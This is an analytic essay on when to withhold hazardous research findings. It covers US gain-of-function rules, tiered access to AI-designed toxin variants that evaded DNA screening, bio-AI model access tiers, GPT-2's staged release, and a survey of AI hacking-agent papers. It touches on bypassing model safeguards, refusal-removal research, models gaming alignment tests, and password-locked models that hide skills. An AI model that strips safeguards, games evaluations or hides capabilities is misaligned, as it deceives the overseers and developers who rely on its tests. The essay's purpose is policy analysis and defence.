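Trump's May 2025 order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but the office took more than fourteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, replaces the 2024 policy and three earlier ones.

It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban covers experiments that seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, and that could also seriously harm society. The outcomes largely follow the Fink report, but they omit weaponisation as a separate item and add two others: making people, animals or plants more susceptible to a microbe, and recreating an extinct or eradicated one. The old list of 15 agents is gone, so work on any harmful microbe or toxin can count. A separate ban covers life-sciences research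 in "countries of concern", or by people and institutions of concern elsewhere abroad.

If experts would see a more than trivial chance of one of the seven outcomes, the project counts as "potential" dangerous research, and an agency can fund it only after a new federal board has reviewed it. The board's main job is to make sure the project won't cross into the banned category. The distinction between a "substantial risk" and a "non-trivial likelihood" is therefore important, but the policy sets no threshold between them.

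The researcher must first state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. If it might, the researcher and an institutional committee of at least five experts assess the risks and benefits and plan how to avoid the banned outcomes. An official at the institution certifies the application, and the funding agency checks it. The board then makes a recommendation, within 90 days where possible, and the agency decides. Each year the board can also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not dangerous, which gives researchers some reason to answer carefully.

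A single board whose members must have no conflicts of interest partly answers Harris's objection, although the agencies that fund the research also set up the board. Reason (2025) reports that biosafety advocates would prefer public oversight outside the department that funds the work, a change that would require an act of Congress.

A researcher whose work may have broken the rules must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that violate the rules can lose their current federal grants and be barred from new life-sciences funding for up to five years. Grant agreements must also describe compliance as "material" to the government's payments, which brings in the False Claims Act. Under that law, the government can recover three times its losses from those who obtain money through false statements.

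The rules on publication are far less strict. Authors must describe their precautions in the cover letter if a journal asks them to identify such research. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures, and editors "could consider" stricter review than usual. Nobody has to submit a manuscript to the government for approval. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by the health department's preparedness agency, adds that the government does not intend to impede publication.

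Funding agreements provide some control over information. A project's risk-reduction plan can limit information sharing and require researchers to warn the publisher before submitting a manuscript. Once an agency has funded the project on those terms, the researchers must follow them. Under the policy, institutions should also avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. Because the binding rules on communication are part of the grant, officials and researchers can settle them before there is anything to publish.

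Purely computational research is exempt from the ban unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Researchers can use federal money to build software or AI models for biology, and even to design new microbes on a computer. The ban or the board's review applies once they propose to physically produce a design that meets either definition. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a White House group will follow developments where biology and AI meet, but the policy gives this group no power to stop a project. A researcher could therefore publish a dangerous design for others to use without doing anything the policy bans.

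NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defended the policy in the *Wall Street Journal*. In the passage quoted by Nextgov, he argued that some research is too risky to pursue, that all of biomedicine has to watch for such risks, and that researchers, institutions and funders should answer for how they assess them. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), healthcare consultant Vangie Dennis said the decision reduces risk while keeping support for science.

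Many specialists were unconvinced by the policy. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said she thought the policy was intended to discourage infectious disease research in general (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Even Lipsitch, who has campaigned for tighter rules, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive".

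Lipsitch's point seems the most important. GAO found no broad agreement on how far this kind of research has directly led to vaccines and treatments, so neither critics nor supporters of a ban can easily prove how much medical progress it would prevent. The board's early decisions will matter more than the definitions. Meanwhile, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept every flagged project on hold until the agency could set its own requirements, which left some researchers waiting more than a year after the original order.

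### Publication review as a last resort

Publication review has never been the main control on dangerous biology. By mid-2016, the government had asked its advisory board to review only about six manuscripts in more than a decade: two on the 1918 flu, one on smallpox genomes, one on an anthrax vaccine and the two H5N1 papers. The board recommended withholding details from two of them, then changed its mind. In the known cases, journals published nearly everything, usually with an added explanation of the benefits and safety measures.

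Rules on physical materials have a firmer legal basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties covers laboratory biosafety and biosecurity. The Federal Select Agent Program is a partial exception. It regulates who may possess, use and transfer certain dangerous microbes and toxins, including in private laboratories. Someone who reads a paper about one of these microbes still has to obtain or make it and needs a laboratory.

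Controls before publication also address the risk of laboratory accidents. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) observe in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that the debate has largely moved from deliberate misuse to laboratory safety. In 2015, American laboratories reported 201 potential releases of the most tightly regulated microbes and toxins, none of which caused illness. Editors can't prevent such accidents, because they can happen whether or not anyone publishes a paper. A funder can prevent the experiment or have the researchers change it, as the health department did with three of the four projects it reviewed.

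Early review also has a large gap, because private money now pays for more than half of American life-sciences research. The July policy requires institutions that take federal life-sciences funding to report privately funded work in its two gain-of-function categories, but it does not ban that work. It only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar checks. A journal editor may therefore be the first outsider to ask about the risk when a company takes no government money and works with an unregulated microbe.

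By the time a journal reviews a paper, there may be little left to withhold. The editors who signed the 2003 agreement recognised that scientists also share results in seminars, at meetings and online. Biologists now often post papers on public servers before any journal has reviewed them, and Inder Verma of the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* asked the National Academies what anyone could do about a dangerous preprint. Imperiale wanted funders to identify risky projects at the start and agree a plan with the researchers. In the H5N1 case, the advisory board began debating what to publish only after both teams had made the virus and Fouchier had described the result at a conference.

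## Sharing sensitive methods with vetted researchers

In 2012, the journals handling the H5N1 papers could print everything or cut the methods, but they had no established way to give the details only to scientists who needed them. Managed access fills that gap by having a custodian keep the sensitive data, code or methods and share them only with applicants whose identity and purpose it has checked.

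Life scientists already use managed access for other reasons. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, mention UK Biobank, where a committee checks that applicants are genuine researchers, and GISAID, a virus genome database whose users must register with an institutional email address. Managed access is newer for findings that could help someone cause harm. The fullest example so far is a DNA screening study that *Science* published in October 2025.

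### The flaw and its repair

A laboratory that wants to make a new protein usually orders the DNA for it from a synthesis company. Many of these companies use software to compare each order with known toxins and pathogens. In autumn 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, found that AI protein-design tools could produce variants of the toxin ricin that the software missed. Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, tested it on 10,000 altered versions of a toxin, and it caught almost none of them, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*.

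Horvitz and Wittmann had written up the result as a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. The biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council attended and advised Horvitz not to distribute the study. The team then followed a practice from computer security, in which someone who discovers a flaw tells the people who can fix it and keeps quiet until they have. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann recalls that all the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two.

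A repair that catches ricin might still miss other toxins, so the team tested more widely. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the team generated 76,080 variants of 72 dangerous proteins, mostly toxins, and sent them to four developers of screening software. Before the repairs, the results depended heavily on the tool, and Wittmann says in the Microsoft Research podcast that some tools flagged barely any of the variants most likely to work.

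*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that the repaired tools caught an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work like the original protein. That likelihood was a computer prediction, and the team made no physical proteins, as Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* points out. In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues found in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that two of the four repaired tools also handled a harder test without further changes, and that upgrades improved the other two. They also cite laboratory work on harmless proteins, which suggests that current design tools may not be good enough to produce variants that both function and escape the repaired software. They expect the protection this limitation provides to weaken as design tools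 improve.

Around July 2024, the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade group that now has more than 40 members, about the flaw and the repair. A preprint followed in December 2024 and the *Science* paper in October 2025. *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* (Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi) describes an effort to make such warnings routine. A consortium founded in 2024 has written data-sharing agreements for these warnings and is setting up a permanent working group. A shared channel makes sense because a weakness in one screening tool often turns up in others.

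### What the team published and what it held back

Repairing the software took weeks, but the team spent between 18 months and nearly two years deciding what to publish. Some experts they consulted wanted full disclosure so that people could build better defences, while others wanted nothing published. The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team wanted to stop the wrong people from reproducing it.

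For each item, the team asked how much publishing it would add to what a malicious person could already do with freely available tools. This let them restore much of the information that the preprint had left out. Tessa Alexanian, a coauthor at the nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), says that people who build protein-design tools found the paper more convincing than earlier warnings because it contained real data.

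Three sets of material still seemed likely to save such a person work, and the team gave each its own access tier. From least to most hazardous, they were the variant sequences, the sequences with a record of which ones the software had flagged, and the code that produced and tested the sequences.

IBBIS holds all three. Applicants tell it who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. Alexanian says that most people with a recognisable institution, or a good explanation for not having one, should get access if they have a reason to want it. IBBIS gives rejected applicants its reasons, which they can dispute. Successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything.

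In Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz writes that IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, but gives no date or test for deciding when that has happened. If IBBIS can't continue, another trusted organisation will take over. Horvitz's team also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing the material and reviewing applications indefinitely.

This permanence probably helped persuade *Science*. Its reviewers had asked for some of the details the authors had withheld, and the scheme still lets other scientists get the data and code needed to check the result. An ordinary promise to share data on request would have depended on the authors' goodwill and lapsed when they changed jobs or stopped answering email. Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for a hazardous finding.

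In 2012, *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, objected that nobody could decide who qualified for access. The scheme answers this objection, since a standing committee with stated criteria can at least decide consistently. It does less about his other worry, that information sent to a university would not stay confidential. A non-disclosure agreement gives IBBIS grounds to act against someone who leaks a file, but it can't undo the leak.

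It is also hard to judge how well the scheme works, because there seem to be no public figures on how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has turned down or how long applicants waited. The research organisation Biohub, which restricts some uses of its biological models, says on its *Request for Research Access* form that a review may take up to 30 days. A similar wait at IBBIS would be tolerable for most research but awkward for someone repairing a newly discovered flaw. Wittmann and colleagues used IBBIS again for the data from their 2026 study, so they at least seem satisfied with it.

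It is also unclear how much harm the secrecy prevented. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA supplier and a partner in the study, told Michigan Public (*AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, 2025) that the company had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, so few people may have been looking for the flaw. There is still a good case for withholding the sequences and code, because most readers didn't need them.

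### Tiers for tools and for data

The IBBIS scheme covers one study. Carter and Butchello's framework, which the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published in January 2026, applies the same idea to biological AI tools in general. It also distinguishes between letting people download a model and letting them use a version hosted on the developer's own servers.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
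|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of many species' genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus that doctors use for gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason |

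The checks get stricter at each level. An institutional email address might be enough to download a level 2 model. For level 3, the developer might also hold a video call with the applicant and look at their publications. For level 4, it would check grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the project.

Hosting is the most useful part of the framework. The developer can watch for odd patterns of requests, keep safeguards in place and cut off a user's access, none of which is possible once someone has downloaded the model. Hosting can also help legitimate users, many of whom lack the computers or skills to run a large model themselves.

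Carter and Butchello acknowledge several problems with managed access. Legitimacy checks tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Foreign scientists may not trust a platform run by the US government, and some researchers fear that identifying themselves could make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. Small organisations struggle with the cost. One unnamed organisation in their study, whose materials closely match those from the *Science* paper, expected to spend staff time verifying each user and possibly money on lawyers. Managed access can also make it harder to publish, because most scientific journals and many funders require researchers to make their data and tools openly available.

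Other proposals would control training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The vast majority would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Level 1 includes the genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Level 4 covers data that could teach a model how to make viruses from families with pandemic potential more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity. The controls would apply to newly created data, and governments would lift them for a pathogen causing a major outbreak.

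There is some evidence that such controls would work. When developers left certain viral data out of the training of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans then improved its predictions about them. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if society controls the data needed for harmful fine-tuning, releasing models openly becomes less worrying. They admit the levels would need revision if models can learn the dangerous properties from ordinary sequence data.

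For the most sensitive data, they recommend trusted research environments, where scientists bring their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers work this way with patient records, although rarely to train large AI models. A model trained on highly hazardous data would also have to stay inside the environment. EBRC (2026), an engineering biology research consortium, makes a related proposal for biological data held by the US government. It argues that tiered access would let agencies safely share more data, so managed access need not reduce sharing.

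### A technique for open-weight models

Suppose a university team discovers a fine-tuning technique that raises a popular open-weight model's score on a hazardous biology test from 20% to 55%. The best published technique raises it to 30%. Nobody has asked the team to keep the technique secret, but they want to follow the IBBIS example.

They would first privately warn those who can act on the finding, including the developers of the affected models, companies about to release new weights, and government testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. The warning should also reach Chinese developers, since they make many of the strongest open models. Warning them could be difficult if the custodian were an American agency, or if export controls applied.

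The team would then compare each item with what is already public. An attacker can already reach 30% with the published technique, so withholding the new one denies them at most another 25 percentage points. If the published technique reached 50%, the team would have little reason to withhold anything.

Researchers could publish how much the new technique raised the score, which models they tested and how the older technique performed. Developers could use this to enlarge their safety buffers. Even announcing the result without the method carries some risk, because other groups would learn that a large improvement is possible. But without the announcement, developers who did not get the private warning would go on underestimating what their models can do.

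The team would withhold the fine-tuned weights, the model's answers to the hazardous questions and any specialist training examples. Whether it can publish the technique depends on where the improvement comes from. If most of it comes from the examples, the team can publish the general method and demonstrate it on a harmless subject. If the method works with any reasonable data, even a harmless demonstration would give an attacker everything they need. The team would then have to withhold the method as well, and reviewers would have to examine it confidentially.

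Access could have three tiers:

- Researchers with a confirmed identity and affiliation could see detailed scores, with hazardous content removed.
- Researchers with a relevant project could see the training examples and the model's answers.
- Developers and evaluators could have the technique applied to their own models without receiving the code. The custodian would run it on its own computers and return only the scores.

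The hosted tier borrows from NTI's framework and from trusted research environments. It would matter more for AI techniques than in the DNA study, where the withheld material included tens of thousands of sequences that nobody could memorise. An AI technique may fit on one page, so a researcher who has read it could repeat it in conversation, and the custodian would probably never find out.

IBBIS could plausibly hold the biological examples but would need AI expertise and a lot of computing power to run the hosted tier. A government testing institute has both, but some foreign developers would distrust it. A nonprofit evaluator such as METR might be more acceptable if it had secure funding. An AI company would be a poor choice because it would decide whether competitors could see a method that might improve its own products.

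Few people would need the full technique. Developers need to know how their models perform with it before they publish weights, and they can find that out through the hosted tier. Researchers working on tamper-resistant training would have the strongest case for seeing the method itself, since it is hard to design a defence against a method they can't examine. Hosting platforms would need only a list of the models most affected.

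Deciding when to declassify the technique would be harder than in the DNA case, where repairing the screening software made the details less dangerous to publish. An AI technique can become more dangerous while it is withheld, as open-weight models improve. The custodian should therefore retest it regularly on the newest open models. Diggans suggests repeating the DNA study every six months, which seems sensible here too. If another group publishes the same technique, secrecy has lost most of its value and the custodian should release the method, though perhaps not the hazardous examples.

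The team would also have to move much faster than Horvitz and colleagues, who deliberated for two years. In that time, other researchers could easily find the technique themselves. A custodian with its agreements and review committee already in place could cut the process to weeks.

The repair has no counterpart for open-weight models. Screening companies controlled the software they updated, so the fix applied to every later order. A model's developer can fix the next version, but the technique will still work on copies that people have already downloaded.

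The protein-design tools in the *Science* study were also open-source, and the repair did not change them. The repair worked because a dangerous design does no harm until someone makes it, and most people who want to make one have to order the DNA. The same screening of DNA orders would hinder someone who used the hypothetical technique to get help with biology. It would not stop everyone, because screening is voluntary and some companies sell machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory.

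A technique that improved cyberattacks would meet no such checkpoint. The closest equivalent to the four developers patching their screening tools would be fixing the software that attackers might target, which would involve far more organisations. The team would have to warn them before publishing, and there would be no clear point at which enough of them had fixed their software.

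## What AI researchers do about publishing techniques

AI research has no established body like IBBIS, so a university team that found a dangerous fine-tuning technique today would have to arrange its own warnings and find its own custodian. A paper's authors usually decide what to publish. An employer may overrule them and a conference may reject the paper, but many authors can post their work online before anyone outside the team has looked at it.

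### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so at first it released only a version less than a tenth the size. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

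OpenAI held back the weights of the full GPT-2 model, along with the training data and training code, but its paper described the method. By August 2019, two researchers from Brown University had used that description to train and release a model of the same size, with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. GPT-2 is a precedent for delaying a model's release, but it also shows how short the delay can be once the technique is public. To keep such a model out of circulation for longer, OpenAI would have had to withhold the method too.

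It is harder to say whether the caution was necessary. The lack of misuse might mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, which favours the second explanation, though OpenAI could not have been sure of that in advance.

Kembery quotes Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI during the episode and concluded five years later that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in half a decade. Kembery finds this too deterministic, because dangerous abilities spread through many individual decisions, which people could make differently. Clark's point is strong for models, which are protected mainly by the cost of training them. Many elicitation techniques are cheap from the start, so only secrecy can slow their spread.

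The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large AI companies, universities and campaign groups, published advice on these decisions in 2021. It advised researchers to disclose more about the context of their work and routinely discuss its possible consequences. It advised research leaders to review those consequences earlier in a project and commend staff who identify harmful ones. It advised conferences and journals to have peer reviewers assess how papers address consequences, and to set up a separate process for risky papers. The advice was voluntary and did not specify which findings to hold back. Early review was probably its most useful suggestion, since biologists had already found that little can be withheld once a team has finished an experiment and talked about it.

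### Secrecy levels at Conjecture

Conjecture, a London AI safety company, went further in 2022. Its co-founder Connor Leahy had tried to reproduce GPT-2 as a student in 2019 and decided against releasing the result. He later helped found EleutherAI, an open-source research group where sensitive findings were hard to contain because so much of the work was public.

Conjecture expected that serious work on controlling AI would almost certainly produce ideas for making it more capable. A model is more useful when it does what its users want, so better control can also make it more useful. Since nobody can undo a publication, the company wanted its staff to decide deliberately before sharing anything. It also planned to keep its models private by default and to ask alignment researchers elsewhere whether to publish each piece of work.

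The policy had three levels. Staff could share secret information only with named individuals and private information only within a fixed group, while public information was open to everyone. An "infohazard coordinator" oversaw these decisions. (An infohazard is true information that could cause harm if it spread.)

Kembery objects that the policy did not link technologies to secrecy levels, relied on the coordinator's discretion, and did not hold coordinators accountable for mistakes. Kembery doubts it would work in a larger organisation, but considers its flaws understandable because the company had no precedent to follow.

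The criticism seems fair for a company with hundreds of researchers, where different coordinators might classify the same finding differently. To remedy this, an AI company could borrow from the Fink report's list of seven experiments and name a few outcomes that always trigger a review, such as a large rise in open-weight models' scores on a test of hazardous capabilities. Outsiders could then compare companies' lists without learning any of the findings.

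### The 2023 debate about interpretability

Interpretability was an awkward case for advocates of secrecy because people worried about AI tended to regard it as some of the most valuable research. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares supported the research but questioned whether all of it should stay open indefinitely. He guessed that the field was not yet close to discoveries that would significantly improve AI models, and accepted that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he argued that before researchers understood models well enough to make a real difference to safety, they would probably find ways to make them much more capable, so they would have to start working privately before that point.

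Soares suggested a network of people in different organisations who would share findings with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. Soares also considered it much more important to stop the open publication of research aimed directly at stronger models.

Some readers who replied thought this underestimated the harm of secrecy. One argued that interpretability is partly software development, and that software improves because thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. That reader would rather have AI capabilities six months sooner, with tools that let almost everyone look inside their own models, than have them later without the tools. Another doubted the danger because interpretability had no record of improving models, although a third knew of two recent papers, both from one laboratory, that had used it to do so. Another concern was that if cautious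 researchers stopped sharing, the fastest progress would come from people who expected AI to be safe without deliberate effort.

Others thought Soares had, if anything, understated the problem. One replied that a method for steering or constraining a powerful AI is itself a powerful capability, so effective safety research can hardly avoid producing them. Another proposed secure forums and non-disclosure agreements, but conceded that these would slow the research.

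This debate was mostly about whether interpretability research would speed up the development of the strongest models. The following year, Arditi and colleagues published a finding about refusals that caused a different problem. It made safeguards easier to remove without adding any ability, so a reviewer who considered only its effect on capabilities would have approved its publication.

### What authors of hacking agents report

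Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined how researchers handle this decision in one hazardous area, penetration testing, which means breaking into computer systems to find their weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission. They collected 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that each introduced an AI agent for this purpose. Such an agent is a scaffold built for a hazardous subject, one of the materials it makes most sense to restrict. Anyone who has the code can aim it at another target, and connecting it to a stronger model makes it more dangerous.

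Happe and Cito found 35 of the papers in a database of published research. They found the other 19, all preprints, by following citations to two early papers, one of which they had written themselves. They coded each paper on eleven aspects of ethics, which they derived from the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computer research, and from the 2026 rules of six security conferences. For most aspects, they recorded whether a paper addressed the aspect explicitly, partly or not at all. For example, a paper got partial credit for recognising dual use if it only mentioned possible misuse, and full credit if it gave a concrete example. Happe coded the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two AI models then coded them again, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

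| What the authors reported | Papers, out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Protecting the experiment or its immediate target from the agent | 49 |
| Recognising that others could misuse the work | 31 |
| Releasing the code, or printing the offensive prompts | 27 |
| Bypassing a model's safeguards | 9 |
| Taking at least one specific countermeasure against misuse | 8 |
| Withholding code or limiting access for security reasons | 4 |
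| Warning that stronger models would increase the potential for abuse | 2 |
| Telling the model's provider about a bypass | 0 |

Eight papers reported a specific countermeasure, which could be telling the people responsible for the software about a newly found flaw, limiting access to the agent for security reasons, or giving defenders advice tailored to AI attackers. The number rises to 17 if generic advice, such as keeping systems well secured, also counts. Of the 31 papers that recognised possible misuse, 7 reported a specific countermeasure and 15 reported no countermeasure at all.

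Authors who recognised the danger generally released their code or prompts anyway. Of the 27 papers with public code or prompts, 19 acknowledged possible misuse, compared with 12 of the other 27. Authors who release such material may feel more need to discuss the risk, or may write more thorough papers.

The coding covers only what authors wrote. A team might have consulted colleagues, warned a company or kept its code private for safety without mentioning it. Of the 27 papers that released nothing, 23 did not discuss availability, and their authors could have had commercial reasons for not releasing anything or not got round to it. When Happe and Cito assumed that all 23 had withheld their code to prevent abuse, and also counted generic advice, the number of papers with a countermeasure rose to 38. The true figure for deliberate precautions could lie between 8 and 38, or higher if authors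 took other steps in private.

The study also cannot show how much harm the releases caused. Most of the agents automated known attacks, so some of the published code may have given criminals little that was new. And because the study leaves out benchmarks, capability evaluations and programs that only generate exploits, it provides little evidence about researchers who publish on fine-tuning or steering. Its most telling result may be that no team reported a bypass to the model's provider, since they could have done so privately and still published everything. Three teams did contact providers about dangerous abilities they had observed, so at least some researchers knew this was an option.

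Happe and Cito recommend a common practice for disclosing bypasses that gives providers enough time to respond before the method becomes widely known. This would work reasonably well for closed models, but providers of open-weight models could improve only their later releases.

### What conferences can stop

Most of the 54 papers predate the security conferences' 2026 rules. All six conferences that Happe and Cito examined now reserve the right to reject a paper that does not deal adequately with ethics, but their requirements vary. USENIX Security, the strictest, requires authors to analyse the effects on everyone involved, weigh the harms, explain why they went ahead, and list either their mitigations or the risks they have left in place. Two others give only a sentence or two of guidance. Happe and Cito expect that authors could satisfy most of these rules by describing possible harms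 more fully, without doing anything more to prevent them.

The machine-learning conferences, where researchers more often present general techniques for eliciting or steering models, also focus on discussion. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) requires authors, in its *Research Ethics*, to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods and to give reasons for their decisions. It strongly encourages them to propose mitigations but does not require it. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, a reviewer who notices a possible reason for rejection, including a breach of the guidelines, must tell the area chair, a senior researcher who handles the paper.

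NeurIPS, another of the field's largest conferences, says its code of ethics applies to authors and organizers. The code also informs a checklist that authors complete when they submit a paper. In the 2025 checklist, authors had to say what safeguards they had put in place before releasing risky data or models. The checklist also included a general question about harmful effects but none about safeguards for risky methods, which is the most important gap for techniques.

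NeurIPS can send papers that raise concerns to separate ethics reviewers. In its call for these reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes past cases in which authors received substantial guidance and were invited to revise and resubmit. The organisers do not publicly label flagged papers, and if a paper is accepted, its authors can choose whether to publish the ethics reviews. This protects authors from suspicion, but outsiders cannot easily tell how often a review changes or stops a paper.

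At FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, reviewers can tick a box to flag a worrying paper. The program chairs then investigate, may bring in more reviewers, and consider the results in their final decision.

Under these procedures, a reviewer can raise an objection, but the conference organizers decide what to do about it, and they can reject the paper or ask for changes. Neither keeps a technique secret if the authors have already posted it as a preprint, as Arditi and colleagues had done with the refusal finding. Rejection may still discourage some authors, because acceptance at a leading conference helps their careers. That incentive would work better if authors knew before posting which findings a conference would refuse.

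### What companies withhold from readers

A company has far more control over publication than a conference because it can stop its staff from publishing. It can also choose what outside evaluators may reveal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company does not publish all of its safety information because some of it could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. The company's alternative is to give evaluators deep access and let them report their evidence and conclusions.

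An evaluator may have to leave much of its evidence out of a published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR shared its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

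METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) likewise describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing but cannot judge whether it supports the findings.

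METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Readers can partly check this finding against the test scores in the public version of the report. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but readers mostly have to trust METR on this because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have appeared otherwise.

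The redacted evidence concerned the pace of Anthropic's research. Outsiders don't know whether any of it would help someone get more out of an open-weight model, so the redactions don't prove that the company is hiding an elicitation technique. The case is still relevant because Anthropic's reason for secrecy was that the information would help others build more capable AI, and that reason could apply to many techniques.

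This reason is also hard to separate from self-interest. In a letter to a committee of the British House of Commons on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), said the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. Keeping a secret can both protect a company's lead and slow down a dangerous race, so we can infer little from a company's decision to withhold something about which purpose matters more to it. White refused to give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

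The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne acknowledged the case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of print, but argued that a parliamentary committee could still see it in confidence. This is a good argument, and managed access is based on the same idea. Each additional reader increases the chance of a leak, but White did not explain in the letter why the committee could not handle the material safely.

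Earlier redactions seem to have mattered less. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed what the published version left out: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background about an interim report. None of it affected the conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report, notes that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public tests, monitoring and a staff survey, but does not assess whether it was right to leave that evidence out. It would be useful for future reviews to do so, because few outsiders other than evaluators who have seen the evidence can judge whether the stated reason for secrecy is genuine.

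Secrecy is especially harmful in a young field. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on an alignment test because training taught it to game the test. An auditor can check a company's accounts in private because accountants largely agree on the rules, but researchers are still working out how to assess AI risk and need to see one another's evidence to do so. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a good reason to have more people examine it.

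### Why evaluators need published techniques

Withholding an elicitation technique can also make other developers' safety tests misleading. Suppose a large company privately discovers a fine-tuning method that raises a typical open-weight model's score on a hazardous test from 45 to 65, and experts consider a score of 60 dangerous. A smaller developer tests its own model with the best published method and gets 45. It adds a 10-point safety buffer, expects the model to score no higher than 55, and publishes the weights. If the large company's method leaks, or another group discovers it, people can push the published model past the danger level.

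The large company could have warned the smaller developer privately, but only if it knew that a release was coming and was willing to help a competitor. Publication reaches developers and evaluators that the company has never heard of, but it also reaches attackers.

OpenAI faced a version of this conflict with gpt-oss, when it described its worst-case fine-tuning only in general terms. A small laboratory that wants to run an equally demanding test before releasing its own model has to work out many of the details itself. If it runs the test badly, its model will appear safer than it is.

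The published comparisons of elicitation methods on password-locked models are valuable because other evaluators can repeat them without handling dangerous material. The skills the researchers hid in these models, such as programming, were harmless. Researchers who develop new elicitation methods could reasonably use the same kind of model to show that their methods work.

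## When withholding a technique reduces harm

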